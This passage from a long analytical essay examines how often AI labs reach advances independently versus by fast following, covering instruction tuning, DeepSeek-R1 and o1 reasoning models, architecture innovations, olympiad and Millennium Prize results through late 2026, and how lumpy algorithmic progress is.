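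BigScience and Google probably worked independently too. BigScience put out an open call for people to write requests, and 36 contributors from 24 institutions in eight countries produced 2,073 templates for 177 datasets. It is hard to believe that BigScience read Google's paper, organised all this, trained several models and wrote up the results in six weeks. The project must have been well under way when FLAN appeared, so the two discoveries must have come within months of each other.

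The results also disagree in a way that copying wouldn't explain. Wei and colleagues at Google found that instruction tuning made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks. BigScience found that it helped a model with only 3 billion, perhaps because BigScience used more varied templates or started from a different type of model. A team that began by reading Google's paper would have had good reason not to try a model as small as T0.

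It is less clear that either team worked independently of Natural Instructions, which came out more than four months before FLAN and is cited in both the FLAN and BigScience papers. Mishra and colleagues later described FLAN and the BigScience work as concurrent with their own, which is generous given the dates. Google's paper credits Maarten Bosma with the original idea but doesn't date it.

The three teams also had the same earlier work to build on. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that a large model could attempt a task from a written description, and researchers had been training single models on many tasks since the 1990s. Combining the two was an obvious next step for anyone who knew both. GPT-3 may have been a shared prerequisite, like the new chip in the race model.

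### OpenAI's earlier product

OpenAI was ahead of all three. A footnote in its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) dates the first deployed version of InstructGPT to January 2021, three months before Natural Instructions and eight before FLAN. According to Ouyang and colleagues, the early versions learned only from answers people had written, without the rankings. This training was therefore a form of instruction tuning that used customers' requests instead of public datasets.

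Anyone with access to OpenAI's service could have noticed that some of its models followed instructions. In November, four months before the paper, SiliconANGLE (2021) described the Instruct series as one of the service's most significant improvements. Webson and colleagues used the same service to test GPT-3, but chose the ordinary version. There is no evidence that they or Google got the idea from OpenAI's product, but nobody can be sure that a group working after January 2021 was unaware of it.

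The public record therefore shows that OpenAI had an eight-month lead, though it hardly looked like one at the time. OpenAI had the method working in a product while its rivals had described it in papers, and most people heard of the papers first.

### One discovery or two?

The term "instruction tuning" covers two methods that people often treat as one. Training on many tasks phrased as requests teaches a model to do what a request says. Training on human preferences teaches it which of several acceptable answers people like best. InstructGPT used both, while FLAN and T0 used only the first.

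Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data and compared the results with InstructGPT on requests from OpenAI's customers. People preferred InstructGPT to a shared baseline 73 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for the FLAN version and 27 per cent for the T0 version. Public datasets mostly contain questions with a definite answer, because those are easy to mark. But about 57 per cent of customers' requests asked the model to write or brainstorm, and only about 18 per cent were for classifying text or answering questions. Some of InstructGPT's advantage therefore came from its data, which OpenAI had because it had customers.

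It makes more sense to count instruction tuning as two discoveries. Several groups found that training a model on many tasks helps it with new ones, and at least two of them probably did so independently. Training on human preferences came from a single line of work. A 2017 paper by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, with Christiano as lead author, introduced this form of it, using human judgements to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. OpenAI then applied the method to summarising text and to InstructGPT, and Christiano also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. The closest rival work mentioned in that paper is a 2021 paper led by Amanda Askell at Anthropic. But several of Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and Askell also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper.

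Preference training, which Christiano helped to invent, had been public for years, so rivals could have used it on a general-purpose language model at any time after GPT-3 appeared. They only needed to see that it was worth the trouble. This is closer to Yudkowsky's picture than to Christiano's.

The size of the gain also poses a problem for Christiano, who had set a fourfold limit for clever ideas in translation. InstructGPT's training let a model beat one with more than 100 times as many parameters, and it used less than 2 per cent of the computing power and data of GPT-3's original training. OpenAI suggested that the method mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had. People had been competing to predict text better, and very few had been trying to make models follow instructions, which fits Christiano's point about features that nobody is optimizing. Once people started looking,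 several groups got the easy gain within about a year.

### How reasoning models learn

A language model can often solve a harder problem if it writes out its working first. By 2022 researchers were getting models to do this just by asking them to think step by step. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to produce better working, which can run to many thousands of words.

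*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the clearest account of the method. DeepSeek began with a model that had learned only to predict text. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem in mathematics, programming or logic. A simple program checked whether each final answer was right, and no person or model graded the reasoning behind it. Training then made the successful attempts more likely and the unsuccessful ones less likely.

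Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Rare successes are therefore reinforced strongly. If all 16 attempts are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

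This is why the method needs a good starting model. DeepSeek's initial model solved 15.6 per cent of problems on a hard mathematics test. If every problem were equally difficult, that model would have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 tries. A model that solved 1 per cent would have about a 15 per cent chance, so most of the computing power would be wasted. Easier problems can help a weak model, but the method is likely to start working at around the same time for labs with similar models.

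The model from this stage, R1-Zero, scored 77.9 per cent on the same test after 10,400 training steps, according to the revised paper (DeepSeek had originally reported 71.0 per cent). Its answers grew much longer during training, and it increasingly checked and corrected its earlier steps, though nobody had given it examples of this. DeepSeek then used several further rounds of training to produce the final model, R1, whose answers were easier to read and which was more useful for ordinary tasks.

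Reasoning models can also use more computing power when they answer a question. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, solved 74 per cent of the problems on that mathematics test with one attempt at each. When it made 64 attempts at each problem and gave the most common answer, it solved 83 per cent.

### From o1-preview to DeepSeek-R1

The test is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), for strong high-school students. Each answer is a whole number, so a computer can mark it. The 2024 examination had two papers of 15 questions each, so one question is worth about 3.3 percentage points. The labs themselves reported all the scores below, which are for a single attempt.

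| Date | Lab and model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | 44.6% |
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI gives results for o1, not yet released | 74.4% |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek releases R1-Lite-Preview | 52.5% |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba releases QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0% |
| 17 December 2024 | OpenAI releases an updated o1 to developers | 79.2% |
| 19 December 2024 | Google releases Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 73.3% (version of 21 January) |
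| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | 79.8% |
| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot announces Kimi k1.5 | 77.5% |

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time, 9.3 per cent in the results table and 12 per cent in the text. o1 was a large improvement on this measure by either figure. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* calls the combination of language models with AlphaGo's kind of learning "a holy grail for many leading AI labs". Even with that competition, there was still a large gain left for OpenAI to find.

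The length of OpenAI's public lead depends on the starting date. DeepSeek beat o1-preview's score 69 days after OpenAI released that model. R1 matched o1's results 130 days after OpenAI announced them, but only 34 days after the release of the updated o1. The last comparison is effectively a tie, because the 0.6-point difference is less than a fifth of one question. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing the model from China.

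R1 and o1 tied in mathematics but were not equally good at everything. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 tests. R1 was well behind on factual questions, scoring 30 per cent against o1's 47.

A month before R1 caught up with o1, OpenAI had already announced a considerably better model, o3. The announcement, on 20 December, gave o3 a score of 96.7 per cent on AIME. That score is not comparable with those in the table, because o3 probably produced several answers to each question and chose the most common. The same chart gave o1 83.3 per cent, which was its score in September when it chose the most common of 64 answers. DeepSeek had matched a capability that OpenAI first showed four months earlier, but it was still behind OpenAI.

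### Did the other labs find the method independently?

The releases came too close together to be a coincidence. In the race model with six equal labs, the chance that at least four of the other five succeed within 130 days of the first is about 0.3 per cent. With ten other labs instead of five, the chance is still about 7 per cent. Either something had recently made the method workable for everyone, or the later labs were following OpenAI, or both.

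There are good reasons to think the ideas were already in circulation. Within minutes of seeing OpenAI's announcement, Jason Rute, who works on AI for theorem proving, wrote in an online discussion with van Doorn and Topaz (2024) that the approach closely resembled what already worked in his field. Systems there had been searching for proofs and learning from the ones a computer accepted.

DeepSeek had some of the method too. It introduced the scoring formula that compares attempts within a group in a paper published in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. But in that paper a second model predicted whether answers were right, and reinforcement learning raised a small model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems only modestly, from 46.8 to 51.7 per cent. DeepSeek had not yet shown that large-scale training that checked only the final answer would produce long and careful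 reasoning.

*DeepSeek-R1* credits Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo with showing this but doesn't say when they did so, which would settle most of the question. If it was before 12 September 2024, DeepSeek and OpenAI made the discovery independently. If it was afterwards, DeepSeek already knew that a rival had succeeded.

The length of the training doesn't show whether DeepSeek began the work before or after o1-preview. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and R1 needed roughly another 80 hours. DeepSeek could have started after o1-preview, spent months on smaller experiments, and still finished by January. It put the cost of both training runs at $294,000, including some data preparation but not the training of the original model.

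OpenAI's announcement would have greatly helped anyone starting then. It revealed that the method was large-scale reinforcement learning, that the model produced a long chain of reasoning, and that results kept improving with more training and with more time to answer. It included graphs of both trends. A lab that had been unsure whether to spend money on the approach could now be confident that it would work.

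But OpenAI did not say how it rewarded the model. It also hid the raw reasoning from users and showed a summary instead, citing "competitive advantage" as one reason. Many outsiders guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps, as AlphaGo does, or that a second model graded each step. DeepSeek tried both ideas, reported that neither had worked well for it, and then succeeded with something simpler. This suggests that DeepSeek worked out the details itself, though it may have been trying to reconstruct o1.

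On 28 January 2025, Mark Chen, then OpenAI's senior vice-president of research, wrote on X that DeepSeek's paper showed that it had "independently found some of the core ideas" behind o1. Chen knew how o1 worked, so he was well placed to judge whether the ideas were the same, and his remark is more credible because it conceded something to a competitor. He was much less able to judge how DeepSeek had arrived at the ideas, because he couldn't have determined from the paper what DeepSeek had learned from o1. "Some of the core ideas" also leaves open the possibility that DeepSeek had missed others.

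Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced Kimi k1.5 on the same day that DeepSeek announced R1, so neither can have copied the method from the other's paper. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot reported that it used neither tree search nor a model to score each step. The two companies may have exchanged ideas informally, and both had seen o1, but they seem to have arrived at the same simple method separately. They are therefore a stronger example of independent discovery than OpenAI and DeepSeek. Their case shows that more than one lab can quickly work out the details of a method once labs know it exists, but not that they would have looked for it so soon without OpenAI's example.

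The most likely account is therefore that the general idea was widespread before o1, OpenAI's success persuaded others to pursue it seriously, and DeepSeek and Moonshot then worked out much of the detailed method themselves. By the strict test, this is fast following, because the later labs knew a rival had succeeded, although they copied much less than a lab that takes over a finished design.

### The dispute over OpenAI's outputs

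OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of a more direct kind of copying called distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. *Entrepreneur*'s *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports that OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had proof that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence", though Fortune (2025) notes that he gave no details. AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) found that OpenAI hadn't disclosed specific evidence either.

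DeepSeek answers part of the charge in its revised paper. It says that it trained its base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it did not deliberately include text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of that training. It admits that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that its model may have learned from them indirectly. Those answers are unlikely to include any from o1, because the base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview was released. The reasoning examples that DeepSeek used to start R1's training came from R1-Zero, and people and another DeepSeek model then tidied them up.

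Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports outside researchers' views of the rebuttal. Sun found it as convincing as anything a publication could offer. Tunstall couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's answers, but thought that other labs' attempts to repeat the work showed it didn't need to. These attempts are good evidence that the method works without distillation, but they can't prove that DeepSeek used none.

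The accusation, even if true, would not settle whether DeepSeek's work was independent. DeepSeek could have trained on OpenAI's answers and still found the reinforcement learning method by itself, or it could have used none of those answers and taken the idea of a reasoning model from the announcement of o1. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that DeepSeek had new ideas and built them on other people's published work, which may be the fairest description even if OpenAI was partly right about the data.

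A language model trained on a large part of the web has also been trained on a lot of text generated by rivals' models, whether or not anybody at the lab intended it. Complete independence between labs may therefore no longer be possible. Historians of science never had this problem, because a scientist could honestly say she hadn't heard of a rival's work.

### How long OpenAI had the method

OpenAI hasn't said when the method behind o1 first worked. Reuters reported in November 2023 that a project called Q\* had solved school-level mathematics problems inside the company, and in July 2024 that the project had become known as Strawberry. Strawberry was also a nickname for o1. If Q\* already used an early form of the method, OpenAI had it nearly ten months before it released o1-preview. But AIME problems are much harder than school-level ones, and the project may have changed its method along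 the way.

Ten months is probably near the upper limit, then. By 12 September 2024, OpenAI had trained o1-preview, a stronger o1 and a version for programming contests, and had tested them for safety. It could hardly have done all that in under three months. A range of three to ten months seems reasonable, with the middle or upper part more likely than the bottom.

This would make OpenAI's real lead much longer than the public one. Suppose DeepSeek first got the method working in October 2024, a month before it released R1-Lite-Preview. OpenAI would then have been between four and eleven months ahead, although users saw a gap of ten weeks. Nobody outside the two companies can say when DeepSeek first got it working, but if it was before October, the lead was shorter and the case for independent discovery is stronger.

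The announcement also makes it hard to know how long OpenAI could have stayed ahead if it had kept quiet. After September 2024, every rival knew what to aim for, so how quickly they got there is evidence about fast following. The best evidence about independent discovery comes from the months before. By February 2024, DeepSeek had its scoring formula, theorem-proving researchers had a similar approach, and many leading labs wanted to combine language models with AlphaGo-style learning. Seven months later, none of them had published anything comparable to o1.

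## AI advances that one lab reached alone

Instruction tuning and reasoning models may be well-known examples of labs reaching the same advance at about the same time partly because they fit the crowded-field argument. A fairer test starts from a list of advances compiled for another purpose.

Barnett (2025) made such a list in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* to find out how much computing power it takes to invent something. Barnett, who works at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, traced 36 techniques used in the main training of two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, to the papers that introduced them. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) uses a similar method, tracing each innovation to its earliest publication and checking which of ten large models used it. Neither study looked for second finders, so there was no reason to favour multiples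 or singletons when choosing what to include.

Barnett classifies eight of the 36 techniques as changes to a model's architecture, meaning the layout of its network. The first eight rows below cover all eight. The last three rows are famous cases from outside that group, which are useful as examples but can't count towards a rate.

| Advance | First to publish | Second finder | Gap | Was the second independent? |
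|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google, June 2017 | None known | – | Rivals used the paper |
| RMSNorm, a cheaper way to keep a network's numbers in range | University of Edinburgh, October 2019 | Google, October 2019 | 1 week | Almost certainly |
| SwiGLU, a change to part of each layer | Google, February 2020 | None known | – | Rivals used the paper |
| Rotary position embedding, a way to encode word order | Zhuiyi, a Chinese company, February 2021 | None known | – | Rivals used the published work |
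| Grouped-query attention, which saves memory when a model answers | Google, May 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi, May 2023 | A few days | Yes |
| A higher rotary base frequency, which helps with long texts | A hobbyist on Reddit, June 2023 | Meta, August 2023 | 2 months | Unclear |
| Fine-grained experts: many small sub-networks, only a few of them used for each word | DeepSeek, January 2024 | A group based mainly in Warsaw, February 2024 | 1 month | Probably |
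| Multi-head latent attention, which compresses a model's record of the text so far | DeepSeek, May 2024 | None known | – | Rivals used the paper |
| *Speculative decoding*: a small model drafts several words and a large one checks them together | Google, November 2022 | DeepMind, February 2023 | 9 weeks | Yes, but both had the same owner |
| *Flow matching*, a way to train a model to turn random noise into images | University of Texas, September 2022 | New York University, September 2022; Meta, October 2022 | 3 to 4 weeks | Almost certainly |
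| *The scale-up to GPT-3* | OpenAI, May 2020 | DeepMind, trained by December 2020 | 7 months | No |

Grouped-query attention is the clearest case of labs reaching the same advance independently. The Abu Dhabi institute released its Falcon-40B model within days of Google's paper, but had started training it in December 2022, so it can't have taken the idea from the paper. RMSNorm is almost as clear a case. Google used the same simplification in its T5 model, which it published a week after the Edinburgh paper, following a project that must have taken many months.

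Three of the eight architecture changes therefore probably had a second, independent discoverer, and a fourth may have had one. That is a much higher share than Clancy found in science as a whole, but the sample is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 76 per cent. All eight ideas also ended up in leading models, so they are more like important scientific discoveries than average ones.

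The short gaps between independent discoveries are weaker evidence than they seem, because publication keeps slower rivals out of the record. A team that would have needed another two years to find grouped-query attention read about it instead, so it was never recorded as a second finder.

The timing of the three flow matching papers may also reflect a shared deadline. All three appeared at the same machine-learning conference, which had a submission deadline at the end of September 2022, so the three groups could have had the idea in different months.

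### What ended the advantage

Publication ended the inventors' advantage for all four changes that nobody else is known to have found independently. OpenAI built its first GPT model on the transformer a year after Google described it. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, was recommending rotary embeddings within about two months of their publication. Moonshot used DeepSeek's latent attention in its Kimi K2 model fourteen months after DeepSeek published it. Nobody knows how long the inventors would have kept their advantage if they had not published.

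Only one lab reached the transformer, the most important advance in the sample. This fits poorly with the idea that valuable discoveries attract the most competitors. The cost of the experiments can't explain why no other lab got there. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ calculations, and Google ran them on a single machine with eight chips. Dozens of companies and universities could have afforded that, and many of them were trying to improve translation with other approaches.

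With GPT-3, by contrast, other labs already had the approach. OpenAI took a known design and made it about ten times larger than the biggest comparable model, which Microsoft had announced three months earlier. Rivals lacked the conviction that the extra size would be worth the money. DeepMind finished training a larger model, Gopher, by the end of 2020 but didn't announce it until December 2021, so the public saw an 18-month gap between the two labs instead of the actual gap of about seven months.

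In the future, fewer groups may be able to discover the same idea independently. Barnett found that half of the 36 techniques needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. But the computing power used in such experiments was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and if the trend in hardware continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will need around 1,000 of those chips. Barnett also warns that the list leaves out anything that closed labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have kept secret, so it would miss an advance that one of them had long kept to itself.

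### The mathematics olympiad

An advance can surprise people because it comes early or because only one lab has it. The International Mathematical Olympiad shows why we should distinguish the two.

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano set out the terms of the forecasts that he and Yudkowsky had made in November 2021. They had forecast whether an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 could win a gold medal under the contest's time limits. Christiano also gave a probability of less than 4 per cent that an AI would solve the hardest problem of the year, and about 20 per cent that one would win a bronze or silver medal.

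He also worked out in advance how much the result should count. He took Christiano's forecast of a gold medal as 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as 16 per cent, so a gold should double the weight an observer gives to Yudkowsky relative to Christiano. Without a gold, Christiano's relative weight should rise by a factor of only 92/84, or about 1.1. He later added that neither had thought about the question very carefully, and that it would be reasonable not to update much.

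OpenAI announced a gold-level score on the International Math Olympiad on 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind announced one two days later. Both solved the same five of the six problems, scoring 35 out of 42. OpenAI said its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language (quoted in Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Commenters on Christiano's post disagreed about whether this met the exact terms of his bet with Yudkowsky, but it was close enough to count as a win for Yudkowsky.

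Yudkowsky won the bet because gold came earlier than Christiano expected, not because one lab got far ahead of the others. The result also wasn't much of an advance on the year before. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written just before the 2025 contest, points out that Google's AlphaProof, with help from a geometry program, had already solved four of the six problems in 2024. It finished one point short of gold, although it took up to three days on some problems.

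The two-day gap is still weak evidence of a close race. The olympiad takes place once a year, and labs want fresh problems because a model may have seen the old ones in its training data. If one lab had reached gold-medal level in August 2024 and another ten months later, in June 2025, both would have announced gold in July 2025.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Unlike olympiad results, proofs of open problems don't have to wait for a contest. They are easy to date, and a computer can check them. But once somebody publishes a proof, no other lab can show that it would have found one alone. It is better to look at whether another lab soon does something of similar difficulty.

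The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can develop a point where the equations break down. The question was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents running on an unreleased model to show that such a breakdown can happen. OpenAI announced the result on 8 September.

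OpenAI wasn't the only group working on the Navier–Stokes problem. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, had spent almost a year on it with the help of both companies' models, and had a breakthrough on 15 August. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, sets out both sides of the dispute that followed. OpenAI says that on 1 September it heard a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and set its new model to work on all the open ones. The agents solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first of them started.

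The two projects came within weeks of each other, and OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly. But the second project began because of news about the first, so it was fast following rather than independent discovery. It may also have drawn on more than a rumour, because Buckmaster and Alpöge had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. When Buckmaster asked again whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions, he got no answer. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before it became public. The company says it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely.

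A rumour gives a follower very little information about a leader's work, but OpenAI apparently didn't need to know which Millennium problem had been solved, because it tried every open one. Willison estimates that the whole effort, including the failed attempts, would have cost about $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, so only a few organisations could have followed in this way.

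On 18 October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. The proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had made steady progress on both, and Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had settled Kakeya in three dimensions the year before. No other lab is known to have had a proof of local smoothing. OpenAI released the result on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, so if no other lab had a proof, OpenAI was alone with the result for eight days.

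On 20 November, less than five weeks after OpenAI found that proof, Anthropic produced a result at least as hard. Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

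The Riemann proof came earlier than expected. Forecasters with strong records had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently suggested 2050 as a date for an AI-assisted proof of this one. It is less clear whether only one lab could have done it. OpenAI's agents attempted the Riemann hypothesis, among other open problems, in September, and OpenAI announced no solution. Anthropic proved it eleven weeks later. This is the closest there is to a direct comparison, but OpenAI's attempt lasted days, and its models will have improved since.

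Alessandro Maria Masullo may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis, without using AI. Masullo had shared a draft proof with other mathematicians months earlier, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced it a few hours after Alpöge's. Mathematicians are still checking its 900 pages. If the proof is correct, one person and one AI company solved a 167-year-old problem at almost the same time, but this would be little evidence of how close Anthropic's commercial rivals were.

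Yudkowsky responded that people had named this result in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Williams thinks that may be right, but that the ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. The timing of the results matters more to the crowded-field argument. OpenAI had the most impressive result in September and October, and Anthropic had it in November. This resembles leapfrogging, with each lead lasting weeks or a few months. All these results came from two companies, so they don't show how far behind a third or fourth might be.

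### Finding security flaws and doing paid work

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview stood out in 2026 for finding weaknesses in software and cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard that had survived two years of expert review.

It is hard to tell when a rival matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic at first gave access only to selected organisations because of the harm the model could do, and labs with similar abilities have the same reason to be discreet. Each lab also tends to publish its own best finds, which don't provide a common test. HAWK can't serve as one either, because its designers withdrew it the next day. The abilities that matter most for the argument about risk are therefore among the hardest to compare from outside the labs.

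The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often human judges rate the result at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reported on 9 November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had also scored about 21 per cent.

Scores on the index were already climbing quickly before Fable 5.2 doubled GPT-6 Astra's score. When researchers introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored only 2.5 per cent. Odds show the pace better than percentages, which have to flatten out near 0 and 100. The odds of success rose about tenfold in the ten months or so up to GPT-6 Astra, which was in use by early September, and then about 2.6-fold in the two months before Fable 5.2. At the earlier rate, the second rise would have taken about four months, so Fable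 5.2 was roughly two months ahead of the trend, although two points are very little to draw a trend from.

The comparison also uses an older rival model. OpenAI had a newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 17 November, when Epoch AI published a comparison of it with Fable 5.2. The two roughly tied on Epoch's overall index, which combines many benchmarks.

Epoch also gave GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 tasks from its own work and marked the results by hand. Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable. Two separate tests of realistic work therefore put Anthropic ahead, even though the models tie on an index built from many benchmarks. Anthropic may have found something that helps with long, messy projects and hardly affects ordinary test questions, or it may have put more effort into that kind of work. As of early December the lead was less than a month old, which is too new to count as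 an unshared advance in any strong sense.

### How lumpy is progress?

In most of these cases, two labs were within months of each other. Whether a much longer or larger lead is likely depends on how much of total progress comes from a few large advances.

Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, has long argued that one AI project could overtake the world only if AI research were far lumpier than other research, with more of its progress coming from a few large advances. He sees no sign that it is. One of his reasons is that citations follow almost the same pattern in every academic field, after adjusting for each field's average, with a few papers getting a great many and most getting hardly any. If AI is like other fields in this respect, we should expect its advances to be about the usual size.

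However, citations measure how much attention a paper got rather than how much it improved anything. The usual pattern is also fairly lumpy, with the top few papers getting a large share of all citations. Hanson's evidence makes it unlikely that AI is a special case, but doesn't rule out an occasional advance on the scale of the transformer.

In its study of historical trends, AI Impacts found ten clear examples of rare, large jumps. Some happened because somebody decided to build something much bigger than anyone had before. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 nearly doubled the record for the longest span, and the steamship *Great Eastern* was far larger than any earlier ship. GPT-3 was also a jump of this kind. Others of the ten, such as nuclear weapons, followed a discovery about nature.

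One of the ten happened in a field crowded with well-funded competitors, and the competition made the lead very short but did not prevent a large jump. In 1986 two physicists in Zurich found a new class of superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance when cold enough, and laboratories everywhere rushed to improve on them. Early in 1987 a team in Alabama and Houston found one that worked at 93 degrees above absolute zero, up from a record that had stood at 23 until the year before. A group in Beijing announced the same kind of material within weeks.

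Older evidence suggests that algorithms improve smoothly. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) summarises Katja Grace's 2013 review of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Better algorithms had contributed roughly 50 to 100 per cent as much as better hardware, usually in small steps that made progress fairly smooth from year to year. Grace warned that these were probably optimistic examples, because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast.

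An earlier study estimated that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible by training small language models with and without each improvement and measuring how much computing power each version needed to reach the same score. Most improvements cut the computing power needed by less than half, and together the ones they tested made training less than ten times more efficient.

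They then trained models of several sizes to see whether any improvement became more valuable at larger scales, and they estimated that two did. One was the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. The other was a better rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data, which DeepMind published in 2022 to correct OpenAI's 2020 rule. Extrapolating to the computing power typical of notable models in 2023, they estimated that the transformer was worth a factor of 352 and the new rule a factor of 3.7. The other improvements they counted were together worth a factor of only 2.6, for a combined factor of about 3,360.

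These factors multiply, so the fair way to divide the credit is by their logarithms, which add. By this measure, the two large changes account for 88 per cent of the gain, and the transformer alone for 72 per cent. Christiano had guessed that only about 10 per cent of algorithmic progress comes from big jumps.

The 88 per cent figure is less certain than it sounds because it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3. Gundlach and colleagues found that the two changes still accounted for a majority of the total when they varied the key assumption by 25 per cent in either direction. Their total leaves out better training data and is 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate. If many small improvements made up all of that difference, the two large changes would still account for just over 70 per cent.

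Christiano's guess was therefore probably far off for language models, but he was partly right about steady progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave a gain of a factor of about 77 at the scale of 2017, a jump equal to about four years of progress at the earlier study's average rate. The factor then grew gradually to 352 over the following years as labs bought more computing power, without any lab having to discover anything more.

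Measured progress also depends on which model is used for comparison. In the same study, a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each word, is always twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Models of this design appear to become about 63 per cent more efficient each year when compared with the LSTM, but they don't improve at all when compared with ordinary transformers. A lab could therefore report years of rapid algorithmic progress from the first comparison without improving relative to a rival that also uses transformers.

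If the best ideas show their benefits mainly at large scale, fewer labs can find them. An improvement that looks modest, or even harmful, in a small experiment may prove as important as the transformer, and only a lab that can afford the large experiment will find out. In that case, the number of researchers working on language models overstates how many could make the same discovery. However, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that when progress depends on scale in this way, even a large algorithmic improvement brings only a limited advance until the lab has enough computing power to use it. The lab that finds the idea may therefore be alone for longer but benefit more slowly.

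Two large changes in eleven years is about one every five or six years. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one is about 17 per cent in any given year and 60 per cent over five years. Two events are too few to estimate a rate reliably. The study also covers only the first stage of training, and including instruction tuning and reasoning models would raise the estimate.

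## How quickly rivals copy a lead away

Copying can keep leads short even when no rival was close to making the same discovery. As far as anyone knows, only Google came up with the transformer, yet OpenAI was building on it a year later. How quickly a rival catches up depends on how it learns about the advance and what it still has to supply itself.

### What reaches a rival and what doesn't

Publishing a paper makes its ideas available to every lab at once. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) reviewed ten designs from January and February 2026 for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Their makers ranged from the US start-up Arcee AI to China's Ant Group. Several of the techniques, including DeepSeek's latent attention, were already so widely used that Raschka could refer readers to an earlier article about them.

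Papers usually omit the training data, the failed experiments and much of the detail that makes a method work at full size. A lab may also have to wait until it trains a new model to change the basic design. That may be one reason Moonshot took fourteen months to adopt latent attention.

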